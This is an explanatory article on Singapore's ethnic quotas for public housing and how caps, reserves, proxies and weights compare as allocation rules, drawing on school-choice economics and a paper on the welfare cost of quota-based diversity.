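# Ethnic Quotas in Housing Allocation and the Limits of Fairness Metrics

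## How Singapore allocates public housing under ethnic quotas

The Ethnic Integration Policy (EIP) caps the share of flats that households of each ethnic group may own in each public housing block and neighbourhood in Singapore. The Housing and Development Board (HDB), the state agency that builds, sells and regulates public flats, has enforced it since 1 March 1989. The policy divides households into Chinese, Malay, and a combined category of Indian and Others. It applies both when a household buys a new flat from HDB and when an owner resells one.

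A Chinese couple might apply for one of 100 flats in a new block. A ballot sets the order in which applicants choose, and Chinese households may take at most 87 per cent of the flats in a block. If 87 Chinese households have already chosen flats there when the couple's turn comes, the couple may not take any of the remaining flats, although a Malay household further back in the queue may. Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), who model the policy mathematically in *The Price of Diversity in Assignment Problems*, note that people often tell stories of young couples who arrive at the HDB office to choose a flat and learn that their quota has just filled.

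A fairness metric is a formula that computer scientists use to check how equally an algorithm treats different groups of people, based on its decisions. Singapore's Ethnic Integration Policy (EIP) is hard to assess with such a formula because it deliberately treats people differently by ethnic group to create a mix across a whole neighbourhood, which can't be seen in any single applicant's result.

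### HDB and the clustering of the 1980s

Singapore's public housing rules affect most of its residents, whereas in most countries such rules would affect a minority. According to HDB's *Key Statistics* (2025), 76.0 per cent of citizens and permanent residents lived in HDB flats at the end of March 2025, or about 3.2 million people out of 4.2 million. The figure was 76.4 per cent a year earlier, and the 80 per cent that official explainers still quote is now somewhat high. Nearly all of these residents live in flats that HDB has sold on long leases. The income ceiling for new flats rose to S$16,000 a month in August 2026, which leaves eight in ten households eligible, according to CNA's *Higher income ceilings ensure 8 in 10 households continue to qualify* (2026). The ethnic caps don't apply to private housing, so a household that wants to avoid them has to buy without HDB's subsidy.

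The government traces the policy back to colonial rule, when a town plan assigned Europeans, Chinese, Malays and Indians to separate zones. Wong (2012), in *Estimating Ethnic Preferences Using Ethnic Housing Quotas in Singapore*, attributes the importance of racial harmony in Singapore to the violent racial riots of the 1960s. HDB, established in 1960, rehoused a population that had mostly lived in slums and crowded settlements, which broke up many of the old enclaves. The Ministry of National Development (2021), HDB's parent ministry, told Parliament that in those years HDB allocated new flats so that each block reflected the national ethnic mix. HDB placed no such control on resale, which it first allowed in 1971, and ethnic groups began to cluster again as people bought and sold flats.

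S. Dhanabalan, then Minister for National Development, warned community leaders on 6 January 1989 that enclaves would become "seedbeds for communal agitation", according to SG101's government history page, *HDB Ethnic Integration Policy (1989)*. He brought the policy to Parliament on 16 February. Malays had bought 55 per cent of the flats in the Bedok/Tampines zone in the east, he said, and on current trends their share of Bedok new town would reach 30 per cent by 1991 and pass 40 per cent within ten years. Chinese applicants tended to favour Ang Mo Kio and Hougang. SG101 puts the Malay share of Bedok and Tampines above 30 per cent already in the 1980s, which appears to conflict with the minister's projection. Lee (2021), in *30 years of racial quotas in HDB estates & blocks later*, explains that the 30 per cent figure referred to certain neighbourhoods within those towns, and that a figure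 of over 90 per cent Chinese likewise referred to parts of Hougang.

Dhanabalan conceded that the problem had not reached crisis proportions, but he expected it to get worse. Citing the United States, he argued that groupings start slowly but that "once a critical point is passed, racial groupings accelerate suddenly". Benabbou and colleagues connect this to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which segregated areas emerge even though each resident would accept a mixed one. According to a news broadcast from the day of the speech (National Archives of Singapore, 1989), he announced two sets of caps. These would apply to both new and resale flats and take effect two weeks later. The rules immediately affected 35 of the 125 HDB neighbourhoods.

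### The caps

HDB caps each ethnic group's share of a block and of a neighbourhood. The block cap is three percentage points higher because the ethnic mix varies more in smaller groups of households. In Wong's data from 2005 and 2006, a block had 74 households on average and a neighbourhood about 4,000. The table compares the caps with each group's share of the population in 1989, as Benabbou and colleagues report it, and in June 2025, calculated from the resident counts in SMU City Perspectives' *Living in Diversity* (2026).

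| Group | Block cap | Neighbourhood cap | Population share, 1989 | Resident share, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% | 84% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| Malay | 25% | 22% | 15.1% | 13.6% |
| Indian/Others | 15% (13% until 2010) | 12% (10% until 2010) | 8.9% | 12.6% |

The government has announced only one change to these figures, the March 2010 rise for Indian/Others. Lee wrote in 2021 that the authorities did not publish the current limits in full, and that buyers could only ask HDB whether a given block was open to them. SMU City Perspectives still gave the 2010 values in February 2026.

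Each ethnic group's cap was originally set above its share of the population, and in 2021 the ministry explained the gap as an allowance for local variation. That gap has since closed at the neighbourhood level for Indian/Others, who now make up about 12.6 per cent of residents against a neighbourhood cap of 12 per cent. The comparison is rough because the caps apply to households in HDB flats, while the population figures cover people in all kinds of housing. But if HDB households resemble the general population, Indian/Others households would reach the cap in every neighbourhood even if they were spread evenly across the island.

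Malay and Indian/Others households together can fill at most 40 per cent of a block, so a full block must be at least 60 per cent Chinese. Neither minority has a guaranteed minimum. A block of 100 households could have 87 Chinese, 13 Indian/Others and no Malay households and still meet every block cap. SMU City Perspectives describes the policy as giving each block some representation from the Chinese, Malay and Indian populations. That may be the usual result, but the caps guarantee only that the two minority groups together make up at least 13 per cent of a full block.

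A cap takes effect only once a group reaches it, at which point the block or neighbourhood is constrained. Leong (2026), in *Tracking Ethnic Integration Policy*, finds that 24.4 per cent of blocks had reached at least one cap in 1989, 27.9 per cent in 2016 and 30.8 per cent in 2025, while the number of blocks grew from 4,825 to more than 8,000. About 15 per cent of blocks are at the Chinese cap. The number of constrained neighbourhoods fell from 33 in December 1990 to 24 in December 2020, according to a written answer of September 2021 by the Ministry of National Development (2021). Of the 24, nine had reached the Chinese cap, 11 the Malay cap and seven the Indian/Others cap, with three at two caps at once.

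In 2010 HDB added a quota by citizenship. Permanent residents who are not Malaysian may hold no more than 8 per cent of the flats in a block and 5 per cent in a neighbourhood, according to the property site EdgeProp. Leong attributes the measure to the arrival of many immigrants from countries culturally unlike Singapore. These households must meet both the ethnic and citizenship quotas, so a permanent resident family from China may be unable to buy in a block that is open to ethnic Chinese Singaporeans. According to SISV's *HDB Recent Policy Announcements*, a notice from the surveyors' and valuers' institute, such a family can still buy in a block over the citizenship quota if the seller is also a non-Malaysian permanent resident.

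The EIP covers flat sales and HDB's own rental flats, but not tenants who rent from a flat's owner on the open market. The Ministry of National Development repeated in September 2025 that most of these tenants are non-citizens whose stays are temporary. Since 2014, a separate quota has capped the number of flats that owners may rent out whole to non-Malaysian non-citizens at 11 per cent of a block and 8 per cent of a neighbourhood (Ministry of National Development, 2021). The EIP does not rest on a statute. Edward Ti, a law professor, described it in an interview with SMU City Perspectives as a term of the contract to which everyone who buys a public flat consents.

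### The ballot for new flats

HDB launches sales of new flats several times a year, usually before it has built them. A typical estate has four or five blocks of about 100 flats each and takes three to five years to complete. Eligible households pay S$10 to apply for an estate, according to Benabbou and colleagues. A computer then draws the order in which applicants may choose flats, usually with better odds for first-time buyers and low-income families. In August 2026 the government announced an extra ballot chance for each child of a first-time buyer, according to CNA's *NDR 2026* (2026).

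The ethnic quotas apply when households choose their flats. HDB calls households in order, and each may take any remaining flat in a block where its own ethnic group is still below the cap. As households choose, a block can reach the cap for one group and close to that group for the rest of the exercise, while staying open to the others. HDB may offer any remaining flats again in later rounds.

Benabbou and colleagues use two cases, in a block of 100 flats, to show that ethnic caps can hurt or help the same applicant. In the first, a Chinese applicant is 90th in line. If at least 87 of the 89 people ahead of her are Chinese and choose this block, the Chinese cap is full and she cannot get a flat there, although at least 11 are free. In the second, she is 105th, and without caps the 104 people ahead of her could take every flat. If 40 of them are Malay, the Malay cap admits at most 25, so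 the people ahead of her fill at most 89 flats and she gets one. Her chance of a flat in a given block thus depends on her place in the queue and on the ethnicity and choices of the people ahead of her.

An applicant whose ethnic group has reached its cap in a block can pick another block in the estate, if one is open to that group, or try another launch. The remaining flats may stay empty for a long time until a household from an eligible group takes them. In 2004 a member of Parliament raised the case of flats that had been empty for years. Lee quotes Cedric Foo, then Minister of State for National Development, as replying that the government should not compromise the policy "just because there are some holding costs of vacant flats involved".

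### The resale rule

After a minimum period, which Wong gives as five years, the owner of a flat may sell it on the open market. The 1989 policy was new in regulating these resales, since HDB already managed the ethnic mix in new flats. A sale between members of the same group leaves the proportions unchanged, so HDB allows it even in a block where a cap has been reached. If the buyer and seller belong to different groups, HDB allows the sale unless the buyer's group has reached its cap in the block or the neighbourhood. Wong lists the permitted pairs of buyer and seller under each cap, and the same reasoning applies where two caps have been reached.

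| Cap that binds | A Chinese owner may sell to | A Malay owner may sell to | An Indian/Others owner may sell to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Chinese | Anyone | Malay, Indian/Others | Malay, Indian/Others |
| Malay | Chinese, Indian/Others | Anyone | Chinese, Indian/Others |
| Indian/Others | Chinese, Malay | Chinese, Malay | Anyone |
| Malay and Indian/Others | Chinese only | Chinese, Malay | Chinese, Indian/Others |

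The case in the last row has occurred. In December 2020, two neighbourhoods in Pasir Ris and one in Woodlands were at both minority caps, so Chinese owners there could sell only to Chinese buyers, who are still the largest group of buyers in the country. A Malay owner in a block at the Chinese cap cannot sell to that group, which affects how long a sale takes and the price. The rule has the same form for every group, but its effect on sellers depends on how many buyers it excludes.

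HDB updates each block's quota status on the first day of the month, and that status applies to all complete applications it receives that month. An application is complete only when both buyer and seller have filed their parts. A block that was open to a buyer when the two parties agreed on a sale on 28 May may therefore be closed to that buyer on 1 June. HDB tells owners the current quota status of their flat when they register an intent to sell.

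Owners can appeal for a waiver. HDB received about 500 such requests in 2020, when there were 23,100 resale applications, and granted 21 per cent of EIP appeals, up from 14 per cent in 2018. It also gives some households more time to sell, and since 2022 it has offered to buy back certain flats. According to the Leader of the Opposition's *COS 2022* (2022), Dhanabalan had already named buybacks as a last resort when he introduced the EIP.

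### Blocks that were already over the limit

Many blocks already exceeded a cap when the policy began. Wong writes that HDB left the owners in place because it did not want to evict them. A huge resettlement programme had broken up the enclaves of the 1960s. By the late 1980s, however, the government had built up much of the island and, as gov.sg's *HDB's Ethnic Integration Policy* (2020) explains, no longer considered such a programme feasible.

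The resale rule therefore stops the share of a group at or above its cap from rising, but does not require it to fall. In a block where 92 of 100 households are Chinese, the eight other owners may sell only to non-Chinese buyers. The Chinese share falls if a Chinese owner sells to a Malay or Indian buyer, but Chinese owners may go on selling to Chinese buyers for decades. Seven of the 24 neighbourhoods constrained in December 2020 had also been constrained in December 1990, including the areas around Tiong Bahru, at the Chinese cap, and Little India, at the Indian/Others cap.

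### How HDB classifies a household

The rule depends on assigning each household to an ethnic group, which Singapore can do because identity cards list each person's ethnicity. HDB must approve every resale, and it checks each one against the caps as part of that approval.

Wong notes that in 2005 and 2006 an inter-ethnic married couple could use the ethnicity of either spouse. Couples can still choose, but the ministry said in 2021 that, out of fairness to other owners, the choice holds until they sell the flat. For example, in a block at the Chinese cap, a Chinese and Malay couple can buy a flat from an Indian owner as a Malay household. If they could switch to Chinese when selling, they could sell to Chinese buyers while their Malay and Indian neighbours could not, and such a sale would put the block one household over the cap. Because the choice is fixed, the couple must consider before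 buying how each classification affects both which flats they can buy and which buyers they can later sell to.

In July 2021, Pritam Singh, then Leader of the Opposition, raised the wider problem of classification in Parliament. Lee reports that he cited naturalised citizens from Myanmar and the Philippines, non-Tamil Indians, and the growing number of marriages across ethnic and national lines. The caps place Filipino and Tamil families in the same group, so they compete for the same 15 per cent of a block.

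## Caps, reserves, proxies and weights as ways to write a group goal into an allocation

Singapore relies on caps to mix its housing, but a government could write the same goal into an allocation in several other ways. Economists have compared these methods most closely for public schools, because many American districts let parents choose among schools and also try to keep each school ethnically or socially mixed. Their models usually divide pupils into a majority and a minority. Feng and Liu (2022) point out in *On the Asymptotic Performance of Affirmative Actions in School Choice* that "minority" here means the pupils the policy is meant to benefit, who may outnumber everyone else. The results carry over to housing if blocks are treated as schools and flats as seats.

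### Five kinds of rule

Suppose a school has 100 places and the authority wants minority pupils to hold at least 13 of them. Singapore's 87 per cent cap on Chinese households leaves the same number of flats for other groups in a block of 100.

The authority could cap the majority at 87. A cap is an upper limit on the places one group may hold, so any allocation with 87 or fewer majority pupils complies. A floor is a lower limit, here at least 13 minority pupils. *School Choice with Controlled Choice Constraints* (Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues, 2011) uses a model in which every group has both a floor and a cap at every school, and the number of its members who attend must lie between the two.

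A reserve gives a group first claim on some places. In *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013) rank any minority applicant ahead of any majority applicant until a school has filled its reserve with minority pupils. If too few minority pupils apply to fill the reserve, majority pupils take the remaining places.

A proxy is a non-ethnic trait that stands in for the group, such as the average income of an applicant's neighbourhood. An authority that cannot or will not classify people by ethnicity attaches its cap, floor, reserve or weight to the trait.

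A weight adds the group goal to the planner's objective without fixing a number for any group. The planner chooses the allocation that maximises W + λD, where W is total welfare, D measures how mixed the allocation is, and λ is the amount of welfare the planner would give up for one more unit of mixing. In school admissions, a weight usually takes the form of bonus points added to a minority applicant's score.

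These rules differ most when a group applies in small numbers. The table shows what happens to the 100 places if 200 majority pupils but only five minority pupils apply.

| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cap of 87 on the majority | 87 majority pupils, 5 minority pupils, 8 empty places |
| Floor of 13 for the minority | No allocation complies |
| Reserve of 13 for the minority | 95 majority pupils, 5 minority pupils |
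| Reserve of 13 for a proxy trait | A full school, in which the number of minority pupils depends on how many of them have the trait |
| Bonus points for the minority | A full school with between 0 and 5 minority pupils, depending on the bonus and the scores |

Ehlers and colleagues avoid the problem with the floor by assuming that each group has enough members to fill all its floors. Even then, the authority may have to send pupils to schools they did not want. Caps have the opposite weakness, because a school can meet them by leaving places empty. In an example from the same paper, a school with 100 seats may admit at most 50 white pupils. If 50 white pupils enrol and nobody else does, the school meets its cap but is completely segregated.

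Pápai (2023), in the lecture *Axiomatic Affirmative Action Design in School Choice*, calls an allocation wasteful if a student prefers a school with an empty seat to the one she got. Caps are wasteful in this sense, but reserves are not. Hafalir and colleagues mention a parent in Louisville, Kentucky, who sued the school district because a racial quota had kept a child out of a school with plenty of empty seats. The same complaint applies to the flats that stood empty in Singapore for years.

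### How a cap on the majority can hurt the minority

Policies that favour minority pupils can harm them as well as the majority, who lose out when places are left empty. Kojima (2012) showed in *School choice* that, in some markets, such a policy leaves every minority pupil worse off, whichever stable method the authority uses to assign places. An assignment is stable if no pupil prefers another school that either has a free place open to her or has admitted someone with a weaker claim.

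For example, suppose Adam and Ben belong to the majority, and Clara is the only minority pupil. North School has two places and South School has one, and both schools rank Adam first, Ben second and Clara third. Adam will only go to North. Ben prefers North to South, and Clara prefers South to North. Without a cap, Adam and Ben go to North and Clara goes to South, so everyone gets their first choice.

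The authority then sets a cap of one majority pupil at North to make room for the minority. Adam takes that place and North turns Ben away. Ben applies to South, which ranks him above Clara, so Clara loses her place there. She ends up in the seat that the cap kept open at North, although she had not wanted it. Kojima's proof uses a market with the same outcome, in which the only minority student ends up worse off.

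Kojima found the same drawback in top trading cycles, an alternative method in which pupils in effect trade their priorities. These methods fail a requirement that Pápai describes as weak, which is that if a stronger policy changes anything for minority pupils, at least one of them should gain. According to her lecture, no stable method meets this requirement with caps on the majority, or with a policy that raises minority pupils' priority, as bonus points do.

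The example also applies to HDB's ballot, because both schools in it rank the three applicants in the same order. Suppose Adam, Ben and Clara are first, second and third in the queue for flats in two blocks, North and South. Adam and Ben are Chinese households, and Clara is a Malay household. A cap on Chinese households at North pushes Ben into South, where he takes the flat that Clara wanted. Hafalir and colleagues prove that a cap on the majority cannot hurt the minority in this way if all applicants have the same preferences and all schools rank them in the same order. The ballot gives every block in an estate the same order, so the harm can arise only where applicants want different blocks. Chinese and Malay applicants did favour different parts of the island in the 1980s, so the harm is a practical concern in Singapore, though nobody has measured how often it happens there.

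Hafalir and colleagues simulated school markets to estimate how common the effect is. In some runs, caps on the majority made up to 25 per cent of minority students worse off, along with 55 per cent of majority students. They attribute part of the loss to authorities having to set caps before they know how many minority students will want each school. In the simulations, small errors in that estimate noticeably lowered welfare. The results show that the harm isn't confined to contrived examples, but the simulated preferences are artificial, so the percentages need not hold for any real city.

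### Reserves and soft bounds

Hafalir and colleagues propose replacing the cap with a reserve. If the school has q places and caps the majority at m, it would instead reserve q − m places for the minority. With a reserve of one place at North, Ben keeps his place because no minority pupil has applied for it, and Clara stays at South. They prove that for any stable assignment under a cap, either the same assignment is stable under the matching reserve or there is a stable one that some pupils prefer and that makes nobody worse off. In their simulations, replacing caps with reserves improved the result for up to 30 per cent of minority pupils and up to 50 per cent of majority pupils.

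They also compare reserves with no policy, using deferred acceptance. In this standard method, pupils apply to their favourite school, schools provisionally hold the applicants with the strongest claims, and each rejected pupil applies to the next school on her list until the rejections stop. With reserves, at least one minority pupil always does no worse than she would without them. Their example shows why this guarantee is weak.

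Three schools have one place each, and all rank a majority pupil first, followed by two minority pupils, Dina and then Eve. The majority pupil and Eve both want school 1 most, and Dina wants school 3. Without a reserve, the majority pupil gets school 1, Dina gets school 3, and Eve goes to school 2. If school 1 reserves its place for minority pupils, it takes Eve and rejects the majority pupil, who moves to school 3 and displaces Dina. Dina then applies to school 1 and displaces Eve, who goes to school 2. The reserve therefore makes Dina worse off without helping Eve.

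Such cases were rare in the simulations, where on average about 50 times as many minority pupils gained from reserves as lost. Hafalir and colleagues also show that no minority pupil loses if every school's reserve is at least as large as the number of minority pupils it would have admitted anyway. They advise authorities to estimate that number from past years, since pupils might otherwise misreport their preferences to influence the reserves. Pápai describes another fix, which the economist Battal Doğan published in 2016. It identifies minority pupils like Eve, who push someone out of a school and later lose the place themselves, and treats them as majority pupils there. In the example, this restores the original assignment.

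Liu (2021), in *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice*, finds that a cap and a reserve lead to the same assignment under deferred acceptance if there are enough schools. Feng and Liu explain that the results differ only where a school attracts too many majority applicants and too few minority ones, and that two pupils seldom compete for the same reserved seat when there are very many schools. But the proof assumes that the total number of reserved seats grows more slowly than the square root of the number of schools. The EIP's Chinese cap holds back 13 flats in every 100 in every block, so the number of these flats grows in proportion to the number of blocks. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a cap and a reserve would be equivalent in Singapore.

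Ehlers and colleagues extend the comparison to any number of groups. They call limits "hard bounds" if an authority must always respect them, and "soft bounds" if they only change who comes first. Hard bounds can make it impossible to meet two modest requirements at once, namely that no wanted seat stays empty without reason and that the allocation respects priorities among pupils of the same group.

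Their proof uses only two pupils, both from the same group, and three schools with two seats each. School A has a floor of one, so one pupil must go there, although both like it least. Pupil 1 prefers B to C but has priority at C. Pupil 2 prefers C to B but has priority at B. If pupil 1 goes to A, pupil 2 takes C, her first choice. Pupil 1 prefers C to A and has priority at C, so he displaces pupil 2, who goes to A. He then moves to an empty seat at B, his first choice. But pupil 2 prefers B to A and has priority at B, so she displaces him and he goes back to A. When she moves to an empty seat at C, the cycle starts again.

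With soft bounds, a school gives the highest priority to groups below their floors, medium priority to groups between floor and ceiling, and the lowest to groups that have reached their ceilings. It still fills all its seats if enough pupils want them. Ehlers and colleagues prove that an assignment with no wasted seats or justified complaints always exists under soft bounds, and that pupils can't gain by misreporting their preferences. The published article, *School choice with controlled choice constraints* (2014), keeps the central contrast between hard and soft bounds.

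Soft bounds, however, produce a mix only if people's preferences allow it. With them, Singapore's 25 per cent Malay cap would become a reserve of 75 places for everyone else in a block of 100. If few Chinese or Indian households wanted to live there, Malay households could fill most of the block, creating the kind of enclave the government introduced the EIP to prevent. A reserve suits an authority that wants to give a minority access to places it would otherwise miss, but one that wants every block mixed, whatever the residents would choose, needs a hard cap and has to accept some empty flats.

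Ehlers and colleagues add that hard bounds are easier to check, because anyone can count the pupils in a school and compare the number with the limit. The economist Roland Fryer raised a related objection in 2009, arguing that soft targets turn into quotas when auditors can't observe how an institution makes its decisions. Hafalir and colleagues reply that a central authority assigns all school places at once and can show how it did so. HDB could do the same for new flats, but buyers and sellers negotiate resale prices and offers privately, in thousands of separate deals.

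### Which places to fill first

*Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) shows that how much a reserve helps depends on its size and, almost as much, on the order in which a school fills its reserved and open places. In the paper's example, a school has 100 places, 50 of them reserved for local children. One hundred local and 100 outside children apply, and each draws one lottery number. The lottery favours neither group, so 50 locals and 50 outsiders hold the best 100 numbers, and without a reserve the school would admit those children.

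Suppose the school fills the reserved places first. They go to the 50 locals with the best numbers, who would have won places anyway. The other 50 locals then compete with all 100 outsiders for the open places, but 50 of the outsiders have better numbers than any of these locals and take every open place. The school ends up with 50 locals, the same number it would have had without a reserve.

If the school fills the open places first, they go to the applicants with the best 50 lottery numbers, about 25 locals and 25 outsiders. The reserved places then go to the 50 locals with the best numbers among the 75 or so who remain. The school admits about 75 locals, although the lottery, the applicants and the size of the reserve are all the same.

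Boston made this mistake for more than a decade. After the city stopped using race to assign pupils in 1999, it gave children from a school's "walk zone" priority for half the places at each school, as a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and of choice. Its computer system filled the walk-zone places first. Dur and colleagues reran the assignments of 8,333 applicants for K1, a kindergarten year, from 2009 to 2012. Under Boston's system, 47.2 per cent got a school in their own walk zone, compared with 46.2 per cent without any walk-zone priority. Filling the open places first would have raised the figure to 54.8 per cent, close to the 57.4 per cent when locals had priority for every place. They estimate that the 50 per cent reserve worked more like a 10 per cent one. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the city gave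 up walk-zone priority in 2013 once it understood this.

Dur and colleagues prove that, at a single school, enlarging a reserve or filling it later never reduces the number of locals admitted. With several schools, chains of rejections can undo the gain, as they did for Dina and Eve. But if the same group has the reserve at every school, each such change reduces the group's total places by at most one.

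Indian courts have argued for decades over whether members of a disadvantaged group who win open places should count toward the group's quota. The constitution allows the state to reserve government jobs and university places for such groups, and Sönmez and Yenmez (2022), in *Affirmative Action in India via Vertical, Horizontal, and Overlapping Reservations*, distinguish two kinds of reservation. Vertical reservations protect historically oppressed classes such as the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. They work "over and above" merit, so a Scheduled Caste candidate whose score earns her an open post does not use up a reserved one. If 15 of 100 posts are reserved for Scheduled Castes and five of their members win open posts, the group ends up with 20. Horizontal reservations guarantee a minimum number of places to groups such as people with disabilities and, in several states, women.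 If 30 posts are reserved for women and 25 women win posts on merit, the state needs only five more.

In the single school described above, filling the open places first has the effect of a vertical reservation, and filling the reserve first has the effect of a horizontal one. But India's vertical places are stricter than an ordinary reserve in one respect, because only members of the class are eligible for them. In Sönmez and Yenmez's model of the rule, if too few members qualify, nobody else can take the remaining places.

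Combining the two kinds proved difficult. By June 2021, a search of Indian case law found 2,067 cases about horizontal reservations in the Supreme Court and the state High Courts. An earlier version of their paper, *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary* (2021), traces the trouble to a 1995 Supreme Court judgment. If too few women won open posts, the Court's procedure let only women from outside the protected classes fill the gap. A Scheduled Caste woman could therefore lose a post to a woman from a more privileged group who had a lower score. In December 2020, the Supreme Court withdrew the procedure and endorsed one that considers eligible women of every class for the gap. Sönmez and Yenmez had proposed the same solution in 2019.

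Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2020) found in *Reversing Reserves* that people overlook processing order and so fail to distinguish a minimum guarantee from places beyond it. HDB's ballot avoids this ambiguity because it has a single queue and a cap counts every member of a group the same way.

### Chicago's tiers and other proxies

Chicago once used racial quotas in its selective schools under a court-supervised desegregation plan. In 2007 the US Supreme Court restricted the use of race in assigning pupils, and Benabbou and colleagues note that many districts then turned to socio-economic status. After a federal judge ended Chicago's plan, the district looked for other criteria that would preserve the mix the quotas had produced (Education Week, 2019).

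Chicago Public Schools bases part of its selective-school admissions on where pupils live. The district explained that for 2025–26 it sorts census tracts, which are small statistical areas, into four tiers using five socio-economic characteristics. These include median family income and the shares of single-parent households, households whose first language isn't English, and owner-occupied homes. Pupils earn up to 900 points for grades and tests. According to WBEZ's *An admissions change is coming to CPS' selective schools*, 30 per cent of places go to the highest scorers in the city, and the district divides the other 70 per cent among the four tiers, with pupils competing only within their own.

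Benabbou and colleagues model this rule as a cap on each tier's share of places, while *A Stable and Strategy-Proof* (2025), a paper on diversity rules in school choice, describes it as a reserve for disadvantaged pupils. The two descriptions agree as long as every tier has enough applicants to fill its share. If one tier ran short, a cap would leave places empty, while a reserve would open them to other applicants.

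A proxy can only help an ethnic group to the extent that the group has the trait. In Chicago, the overlap between the trait and ethnicity was too weak to keep the previous ethnic mix of pupils. WBEZ's *New admissions criteria for top Chicago schools* reported that in the first year of the new formula, Black pupils' share of places fell at both the top elementary and the top high schools, and the top elementary schools admitted more white pupils than before. Places awarded on scores alone also favoured pupils from upper-income areas, who WBEZ found received 85 per cent of them in selective elementary schools and 73 per cent in selective high schools.

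WBEZ reported those figures when the district was planning to change the system to enrol more low-income pupils. The tiers were still in use for 2025–26. In June 2026 the admissions policy of Chicago Public Schools still included the aim of maintaining, as far as the law permits, the diversity that the district had achieved under court supervision. In April 2024 the Illinois House passed a bill to prevent school closures in Chicago before February 2027, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Selective Success*, a think-tank brief that defends the selective schools. WTTW News reported that the bill would also stop the district from changing these schools' admission standards until 2027, when voters will have elected the whole school board.

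Boston has also had trouble with a place-based rule. In November 2025 its school committee voted 4–2 to change admissions to the city's three exam schools, which offer about 1,000 seventh-grade places a year. Superintendent Mary Skipper said that where a pupil lived could make it "sometimes mathematically impossible" for an academically qualified applicant to earn a place (WBUR, 2025). A pupil's address could therefore exclude them as a cap would, even though the rule did not mention ethnicity.

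China combines a proxy with a weight. To help pupils from weak middle schools enter good high schools, it adds bonus points to the admission scores of a select group of them. In *Who gets the bonus*, Dur, Kesten and colleagues find significant flaws in this practice because the authorities must choose the recipients in advance. A bonus is wasted on a pupil who would have got in without it, when it might have helped someone else. The researchers propose assigning the bonuses within the admission procedure, as it fills the places. *A Stable and Strategy-Proof* also uses adjusted scores, and its method keeps the assignment stable and gives applicants no reason to misstate their preferences. Neither approach fixes how many places a group receives, since that depends on who applies and how well they score.

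## How much total welfare a cap can cost

Caps rule out some allocations, so the best remaining one may be worth less to households than the best one without caps. *The Price of Quota-based Diversity in Assignment Problems* (2020) is the journal version of work by Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues on HDB's caps. It proves upper limits on this loss that hold whatever households want, then simulates sales of flats to see how close the loss comes to those limits.

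### The assignment model

The model has a set of households, divided into groups, and a set of flats, divided into blocks. Each household i places a value u(i, j) of zero or more on each flat j. Each group has a limit on how many flats it may take in each block. In a Singapore block of 100 flats, the limits are 87 for Chinese households, 25 for Malay households and 15 for Indian/Others. An allocation gives each household at most one flat and each flat to at most one household. Its welfare is the sum of the values households place on the flats they get, and the planner seeks the highest-welfare allocation within the limits.

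Benabbou and colleagues simplify Singapore's system by modelling a single sale of new flats, with block caps but no neighbourhood caps, group minimums or resale. Their planner also knows how much every household values every flat. HDB doesn't, so the model is a benchmark for what any allocation method could achieve under the caps.

In the model, a flat's value doesn't depend on who lives next door. The calculation therefore includes the welfare households lose when caps limit their choice of flat, but not the benefits of mixed blocks, which are the reason for the caps. The researchers stress that their results are not a moral judgement on the policy.

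### Why caps make the best allocation hard to find

Without caps, a method Harold Kuhn published in 1955 efficiently finds the best allocation. Benabbou and colleagues prove that caps make the problem NP-complete. A computer can quickly check that a proposed allocation respects the caps and reaches a given total welfare. But if P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no method can find such an allocation quickly in every case as the number of flats grows.

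The proof starts from bounded colour matching, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Lines join dots on the left to dots on the right, and each line has a colour and a value. The solver has to pick lines whose values add up to a target, without using any dot twice or picking more than a set number of lines of any one colour.

Any such puzzle can be turned into a housing problem. Each line becomes a household, and its colour becomes the household's ethnic group. Block 1 has one flat for each right-hand dot, and each household wants only the flat there that matches its line's dot. Block 2 has no effective caps. If five lines meet at a left-hand dot, Block 2 has four flats that those five households value very highly. The best allocation puts four of them there, leaving at most one for Block 1. The households in Block 1 correspond to lines that share no dots, and the caps on Block 1 correspond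 to the limits on colours. A fast method for finding the best allocation under caps would therefore also solve the colour puzzle quickly.

Caps add a third element to each pairing of a household with a flat, because the pairing also uses up one place in a group's allowance for a block. *Generalized Hypergraph Matching via Iterated Packing and Local Ratio* (2016) explains that the computer scientist Georgios Stamoulis treated each colour in the matching problem as an extra point with a limited capacity, which turns a two-way matching into a three-way one. His method runs quickly and always finds a solution worth at least half as much as the best one.

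Benabbou and colleagues apply the method to housing. If the best allocation under the caps is worth 1,000, the method finds one within the caps worth at least 500. They leave open whether a fast method could guarantee more than half. If a planner may exceed each cap by a small percentage, she can get as close to the best capped total as she likes, but the calculation takes longer. With a 4 per cent tolerance, for example, a Malay cap of 25 flats would become 26.

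The problem becomes easy again if all members of a group value any given flat alike. It then doesn't matter which Malay household gets a flat, only which flats go to Malay households. The planner can treat the allocation as a flow through a network of pipes. Each group has a pipe as wide as its number of households. This pipe branches into one for each block, as wide as the group's cap there, and each of those branches into pipes for single flats. Standard methods quickly find the most valuable flow. The problem is also easy if every household values all the flats in a block equally, because the planner then only has to choose a block for each household. The hard cases involve households from the same group who want different flats in the same block, for instance because they need different sizes.

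In practice, a computer can find the best capped allocation for a sale of realistic size. With 1,350 flats, Benabbou and colleagues' software took about 30 minutes on an ordinary laptop, and less than a minute without caps. The main obstacle for HDB is that it doesn't know how much households value each flat, and households would have a reason to exaggerate if asked. In a ballot, each household takes the best flat still open to it and gains nothing by misstating its tastes.

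### Two limits on the price of diversity

The price of diversity is the highest total welfare possible without caps, divided by the highest possible with them. A price of 1 means that the caps do not reduce the highest possible total, and a price of 1.25 means that they reduce it to 80 per cent of what it would be without them.

Benabbou and colleagues prove that caps can reduce total welfare by at most a factor of 1 divided by the smallest cap. They start from the best allocation without caps and remove households until it meets the caps. Suppose it puts 40 Malay households in a block of 100, where the cap is 25%. The planner keeps the 25 who value their flats most and leaves the other 15 without a flat. The 25 value their flats at least as much on average as the original 40 did, so the group keeps at least 25/40 of its welfare in that block. Even if the group had filled the whole block,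 it would keep at least 25/100, which is the cap.

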